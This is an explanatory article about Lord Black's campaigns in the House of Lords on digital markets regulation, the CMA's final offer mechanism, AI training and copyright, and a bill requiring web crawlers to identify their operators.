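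Designation lets the CMA impose a conduct requirement, a rule written for the designated company and activity, but does not itself oblige the company to pay anyone. The rule might require the company to trade on "fair and reasonable terms" or forbid it to discriminate between customers. If the company breaks the rule, the CMA can order it to comply and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

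The final offer mechanism comes last. Under section 38, *Power to adopt final offer mechanism*, the CMA can use it if three conditions hold:

- The deal involves the company supplying goods or services to another business, or buying or using that business's own.
- The company has broken an enforcement order by failing to agree fair payment terms.
- The CMA could not fix the problem within a reasonable time by using its other powers.

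Each side then names the payment terms it considers fair, and the CMA must pick one of the two offers, not a figure in between. Suppose a publisher asks for £10 million a year, a platform offers £2 million, and the CMA thinks £5 million would be right. The platform's offer is closer, so it would probably win. If the publisher had asked for £7 million, its offer would have been closer. Both sides therefore have reason to make moderate offers and to settle before the CMA has to choose. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* also provides for collective submissions, which could help local papers too small to bargain alone.

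### His arguments over the bill

In December 2023, Black strongly supported the bill at its second reading in the Lords, where peers debate a bill's main principles. In Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate*, he said that two foreign companies took 80% of British digital advertising. He also cited a CMA estimate that Google and Facebook had made £2.4 billion in excess profits from it. He argued that so many people looked for news on those companies' services that publishers could not walk away. He called the bill "AI ready" because publishers might use the same process to negotiate payment from AI developers.

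In Committee in early 2024, he concentrated on the risk of delay. He feared that the final offer stage would come too late to put pressure on anyone. A company could spend years disputing each earlier step, while a struggling local paper took a poor deal to survive. He wanted something closer to Australia's news media bargaining code, which allowed just over six months for bargaining, mediation and arbitration together. That timetable was untested because Australia had never applied the code to a platform. Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, had signed deals with publishers to avoid it.

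Meta exposed a weakness in the Australian approach shortly before the bill's next stage in March, when it announced that it would not renew those deals. In Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Baroness Stowell of Beeston and Lord Black of Brentwood*, Black treated this as proof of how hard some companies would fight to avoid paying. He conceded that the bill could not stop a platform from dropping news altogether, but asked ministers to confirm that the CMA could at least stop one from removing British titles while promoting English-language titles from elsewhere. He also wanted platforms to share their data, because publishers could not price their journalism without knowing what it earned for the platform.

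Black also supported an attempt to change one word in the bill. The original version let the CMA impose conduct requirements where "appropriate", but ministers changed this to "proportionate" late in its passage through the Commons. Lord Faulks, a barrister who then chaired IPSO, tried to restore the original word. He explained the danger in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024). Judges reviewing a regulator's decision normally ask whether it followed a lawful process, but a proportionality test gives them more reason to examine the facts. A platform with expensive lawyers could use that to fight every rule.

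Black called the word "totally otiose", because the courts already tested proportionality, but also said that it imposed "significant restrictions" on the CMA. These claims conflict unless judges would assume that Parliament intended the change to have some effect. A letter from the minister, which Lord Lansley read out, suggests that it would have been intended to, because the Government wanted to give platforms an extra ground of appeal. The letter said the new wording was meant to let a company argue that the CMA had overlooked a less burdensome remedy, without first having to show that its human rights were at stake.

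There was a case for doing so, because the CMA would be writing rules for individual companies and sometimes setting prices. Lord Tyrie, its former chairman, warned that "not all legal challenge or scrutiny will necessarily be wrong". He still leaned towards Faulks's side, and suspected that ministers had added the word to satisfy lobbyists. The technology trade body techUK worried about the CMA's wide discretion, and its *Pro-competition regime for Digital Markets* listed the final offer mechanism as a matter of "freedom of contract".

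Black resisted an extra safeguard for the platforms, but he asked for proportionality when the bill affected his own industry. Another part of the bill tackled "subscription traps", which make it easy to sign up for a service and hard to leave. It required regular reminders and gave customers a new chance to cancel after certain renewals. Black told peers that the *Telegraph* had over a million subscribers, and said that such measures "need to be proportionate" and aimed at bad actors. He cited government figures that only 5% of subscriptions were unwanted and that the changes would cost businesses £1.2 billion in the first year. His objections had wide support among peers and businesses.

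### What became law

In March 2024 peers voted to remove "proportionate" and to restore a stricter test for companies claiming that the benefits of their conduct outweighed the harm. Black did not push his own amendment to a vote. It would have let the CMA call for final offers after the first breach of a requirement to trade fairly, without waiting for a company to defy an enforcement order. According to the News Media Association's *Peers Move To Strengthen New Regime For Digital Markets*, the minister offered an assurance instead, saying that the mechanism should be a "credible incentive to negotiate" and that companies should not be able to hold up enforcement for months or years.

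The Commons reversed the votes on both "proportionate" and the stricter test, and the bill became law on 24 May 2024, the same day as the repeal of section 40. Publishers got the bargaining system that Black had wanted, but with most of the opportunities for delay that he had tried to remove. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* still requires a notice calling for final offers to describe the enforcement order that the company broke. It also kept the renewal rights for subscribers.

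The Cairncross Review, a government-commissioned study of journalism's future that Black quoted to peers, recommended codes of conduct between platforms and publishers. The CMA gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025 and imposed conduct requirements on it in 2026, seven years after the review.

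## What has he argued in the Lords about AI and news publishers' rights?

The DMCC Act binds only companies that the CMA has designated, which leaves out most AI developers, although Black had called the bill "AI ready". Copyright law applies to all AI developers, at least in principle, and from January 2025 his work on AI in the Lords focused mainly on copyright.

AI developers use journalism in two ways. First, they copy vast numbers of web pages, including news articles, and train a language model until it predicts their text well. Second, when someone asks the finished system about a recent event, it may fetch current articles and use them to write an answer. That person then has less reason to visit the newspaper's website, where the publisher could show an advertisement or sell a subscription. In both cases, programs called crawlers visit the websites automatically and copy the pages.

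British law requires the owner's permission to copy a protected work unless an exception applies. In December 2024 the Labour government began consulting on a new exception. It preferred one for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works to train AI without permission unless the owners opted out ("rights reservation"). Ministers also wanted developers to be more open about the sources of their training material. Publishers objected that the plan shifted the burden onto owners, since a newspaper that did nothing would lose its right to refuse.

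### The opt-out plan

Before the consultation finished, Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed copyright amendments to the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already before Parliament. Black spoke straight after her on 28 January 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, he said the amendments would extend UK copyright law to any AI model linked to the country, make AI firms reveal what they scrape and how, and provide the powers to enforce this. He said he was not against AI, and that a proper licensing market would help developers as well as newspapers.

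He then criticised his own party, the Conservatives, for not formally supporting the amendments. He called this "incredibly short-sighted" for a party with a long commitment to the free press. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, had signed the amendments against his own government. The Lords passed them by 145 votes to 126.

Two days later Black set out his practical objections to the opt-out in a short debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries*. He said that advertisers had spent more than £36 billion in Britain in 2023, and that less than 4% of it went to news publishers, who could not afford another large administrative cost. He added that more than 40% of the top 100 English-language news sites blocked no AI crawlers, and argued that if they could not manage it, a local paper or a freelancer with a newsletter "simply would not stand a chance". The figure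 is weaker evidence than he suggested, because some sites may choose to allow crawlers, hoping for visitors or a licensing deal. He also said that no working system of rights reservation existed anywhere. The European Union has had one in law since 2019, so his claim holds only if that system does not work in practice.

His last argument was that the plan would harm AI itself. Researchers expected developers to run out of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Models would then train on other models' output and get worse, like the Greek king Erysichthon, who ended up eating himself. So far, developers have found other training material, including text that models generate, and their systems have kept improving. The argument is stronger for news, because AI systems cannot report on a council meeting unless somebody attended it.

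### Disclosure, courts and licences

According to Kidron's later account, the government used its Commons majority to remove the January amendments, calling them too comprehensive. She proposed a narrower version, and on 12 May Black gave his fullest speech on the subject, basing his argument on property, creativity and democracy.

Black said the government's approach was like making homeowners leave the front door open while strangers carried off their possessions to sell. The comparison is inexact because a publisher still has its article after a crawler copies it, and the loss is what the publisher could have earned from it. His point about ownership still suited a Conservative audience, and three weeks later his party colleague Lord Forsyth made much the same case, calling private property central to a free society.

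He dealt with creativity more briefly, arguing that copyright lets people earn a living from their talent. As well as his Telegraph post, he declared his chairmanship of the Royal College of Music, whose students have a stake in copyright. He gave most weight to democracy, arguing that voters need independent reporting and that AI firms were destroying the business that pays for it by using millions of articles without payment or credit.

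He also argued that developers who had to disclose whose work they were taking would know that "they will end up in the courts if they do not negotiate a licence". Licence fees would then pay for reporting, and no minister would have to set a price.

Disclosure is a sound first step, because publishers can hardly sue over copying they cannot see, but its usefulness depends on how much detail developers must give. A new clause put forward in the Commons on 7 May, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), suggests what a thorough duty would involve. It would have required developers to disclose the addresses their crawlers visited, the type and origin of their data, how they obtained it, and enough information to identify individual works. A general summary of sources would be far easier to produce, but a local paper could not use it to find out whether a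 developer had used its archive.

The second step is the weakest. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the court also rejected its argument that the finished model was an unlawful copy. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal a year later, though Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* warns that the appeal will not settle the whole subject. A publisher might therefore learn from a disclosure that a developer had copied its work, and still have no claim in Britain because the copying happened abroad. Kidron's January amendments would have addressed this by applying British copyright law to any model linked to the UK, which disclosure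 alone does not do.

An American case gives more support to Black's theory. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors could identify those books, and the risk of a trial made Anthropic pay. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the case is less useful to publishers whose articles were free to read online.

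As for the third step, licensing is plainly possible. A speaker in a Lords debate in June 2026 counted 274 agreements between AI developers and content owners. Developers signed these without a British disclosure law, so it is uncertain how many more such a law would produce. Large publishers with famous titles are better placed to get a deal than small ones, and nothing obliges a publisher to spend the money on journalists. The Telegraph was planning to earn more from licensing when it announced its job cuts.

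Peers backed Kidron on 12 May by 272 votes to 125, a far bigger majority than in January.

### How the government won

The Commons rejected the amendment two days later, citing financial privilege, its right to reject changes from the Lords that would cost public money, as enforcing a disclosure rule would have done. On 15 May Black used a question about the value of British creative work for training AI to attack this use of financial privilege. He asked whether ministers now thought the cost of enforcing the law was a reason to "let criminals get away with theft" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

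Baroness Twycross, the culture minister, replied that the country had fought a civil war over taxes and the primacy of the Commons, and that earlier governments had used financial privilege too. She accepted that creators needed more transparency but said this was the wrong bill. She said the consultation had drawn more than 11,500 responses, and ministers would not legislate until they had "a practical plan". She also said that 38% of creative businesses already used AI, so Parliament should not treat the dispute as one industry against another.

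Kidron persisted, and peers voted for further versions by 287 to 118 on 19 May, 242 to 116 on 2 June and 221 to 116 on 4 June. Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records both sides' arguments on 2 June. The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, said that Parliament had too often rushed laws through and then had to start again because they did not work. Kidron answered that the government had rejected one amendment for doing too much and the next for coming too soon, though ministers now agreed that the existing law was clear. She had also hosted a five-hour meeting with AI companies and experts on how to make disclosure work. They had many technical solutions, she said, and agreed that changing the incentives was the urgent need.

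The minister's warning was partly justified, because a disclosure law needs a regulator, a penalty and a rule for models trained abroad, and these are hard to work out in a late amendment to another bill. It was less convincing as a reason to offer no date for any law. Lord Brennan, a Labour peer, had already told Twycross that waiting years for new legislation would be too late.

To end the dispute, the government promised to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months of the bill becoming law, instead of twelve, and to report on progress after six months if they were not ready. A Commons minister confirmed in debate that the report would also cover models trained overseas and who should enforce the rules (Westminster Brief, 2025). The government also promised a parliamentary working group (Parallel Parliament, *Commons Amendments*, 2025). The composer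 Lord Berkeley of Knighton moved one last motion of disagreement on 11 June, and peers then let the bill through. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June, required ministers to study the problem but placed no disclosure duty on AI developers.

### "Existential threat"

Less than three weeks later, on 7 July, Black asked ministers when they would act. In the exchange, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he said AI posed an "existential threat to independent media". He cited figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects much of the world's web traffic, showing that Anthropic's crawlers sent back one visitor for every 73,000 pages they took.

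This was the most extreme example available. Cloudflare's figures for the same period put OpenAI at about 1,700 pages crawled per visitor sent, and Google at about 14. Cloudflare also sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it gains when publishers worry about them. The ratio does not measure how many readers a newspaper has lost, because a crawler collecting training data would not have sent any. It does show that some AI companies send far fewer visitors for each page they crawl than the search engines publishers had grown used to.

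In May, Black admitted that people used the phrase "existential threat" too often, but said that the free press faced one and that, as a consequence, democracy did too. He was not talking about the danger that advanced AI might escape human control, which is what many AI researchers mean by existential risk.

Twycross repeated that ministers wanted to get the policy right. The crossbencher Lord Stirrup said that getting it right too late would be no answer. She agreed, but said that officials still had thousands of responses to read.

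Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, challenged Black most sharply. He read out that day's *Daily Mail* coverage of the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, including the phrase "another femme failure who can't cope", and said that Black should join those trying to raise newspapers' standards. Other peers groaned, but the point was relevant. Copyright protects an article however cruel it is, so McNally's example doesn't weaken Black's argument from property. His argument from democracy is more vulnerable, because he had asked for protection on the grounds that newspapers supply reliable, regulated information. Many people who doubt that IPSO is a real regulator will doubt this too.

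The Telegraph employs Black and would collect licence fees if he succeeded. He declared this post each time he spoke, as the rules require. His opponents also had large financial interests, and many of his allies had nothing to do with newspapers. Actors, musicians and novelists wanted disclosure, and Kidron said that British AI companies had worked "side by side" with her. This makes it hard to dismiss the campaign as a newspaper lobby. It is still fair to treat Black's predictions of ruin as those of an interested party, particularly because he gives no estimate of how much income AI has cost the Telegraph.

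### Enforcing the law that exists

The government published its report on 18 March 2026 and dropped the opt-out as its preferred option. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote in a letter that October that many in the creative industries were relieved, but noted that ministers had still not said what regulation they intended (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Black and his allies had held off the change they most feared, but they had not secured the disclosure they wanted.

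Black asked for less in his next speech on the subject, on 4 June 2026, in a short debate on whether Britain needed a single AI law covering every industry. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, led the debate, and speakers had about two minutes each, which left little room for detail. According to the text published by Westminster Brief, Black supported new legislation in general, then spent most of his time on laws already in force. He wanted the government to direct the CMA to encourage more competition in digital markets, and to make sure copyright was enforced. On copyright, he asked only that crawlers reveal who operates them and what they are for. This was "not a radical demand", he said, and fell well short of proper regulation.

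It fell short of what he had supported in January 2025. A newspaper that can identify a crawler can block it or ask its operator to pay. The newspaper still cannot find out what a developer copied in earlier years or got from someone else's collection. But a rule about crawlers is much simpler to write than one about training data, and it avoids the question of where the training took place.

Black cited Google as proof that regulation works. The day before, Google had said it would give publishers around the world more control over how it uses their work, after the CMA imposed binding conduct requirements on its search business. Black concluded that big technology companies "will not flee" from proportionate rules. The example does show that a British regulator can influence a global product. But Google earns billions from search in Britain and was unlikely to leave over this, while a smaller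 AI company with few British customers might. The announcement was also about control, which lets publishers refuse the use of their work, whereas Black's larger aim is to make companies pay for it. Black also accused ministers of trying to "rip the guts out of the CMA" while asking them to direct it. These positions are in some tension, because the CMA's value to publishers lies partly in its independence from governments.

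Other Conservatives in the debate were more cautious. Lord Harper, whose speech is also in Parallel Parliament (2026), opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles. One peer warned that red tape would favour rich companies with compliance departments and "penalise scrappy upstarts". That objection was to a regulator for all of AI. It is a weak argument against asking a crawler to identify itself, but would be a stronger one against full disclosure of training data, which a large developer could manage more easily than a new one. Kidron had argued the reverse a year earlier, that free copying helped the largest companies most because it let them take over the market before British start-ups could grow.

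Several speakers that afternoon discussed AI systems that might design their own successors, and humans losing control of them. Black listed public safety first among his reasons for legislation but did not elaborate. The minister spoke at length about safety testing, then admitted that she would not "do justice to the topic of copyright". She had seven minutes left, and another peer changed the subject with a question.

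### A bill to identify crawlers

That same month Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, introduced a bill to do roughly what Black had asked for. Hinds drafted it with the NMA, which Black chairs. The bill would require anyone running a bot that takes material from British websites to say who they are, how to contact them and what they want the material for, such as search or AI training. UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) lists a register of operators as part of the bill's official purpose. Hinds called the bill "basic transparency" and said it would not regulate AI models.

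The bill addresses a real problem. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) explains that some scrapers pretend to be human readers and others pose as Google's crawler. A publisher cannot charge a visitor it cannot recognise, and if it blocks too widely it may disappear from search results. But operators who already disguise their bots are the least likely to register them. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons doubted that publishers could easily find the true operator or pursue one abroad, and feared that publishers would have to do the compliance work while the worst offenders escaped.

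A similar bill in the US Congress has prompted a different worry. Brown (2026) notes in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that journalists use anonymous bots to investigate companies without alerting them, and that researchers use them to detect discrimination. A law that newspapers had asked for could therefore hinder their own reporting. The British bill might avoid this because it would apply only to "specified" software, but that depends on what the final text specifies.

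Ministers have so far preferred voluntary measures. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for compulsory disclosure of training data. Ministers responded in August 2026 by promising to look at best practice as part of a review announced in March. In a letter of 13 October, Dinenage asked when that review would appear and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, following a reorganisation of government departments.

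Three days later the Hinds bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles. The heads of eight national newspapers, including the *Telegraph*'s editor, Chris Evans, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, quotes their complaint that debate about AI "fixates on distant, existential risks" while unidentified bots are already doing harm. Black had been calling that harm existential for the previous year. It is unclear what happened to the bill that day. Like most bills from backbench MPs, it has little chance of becoming law unless the government adopts it.
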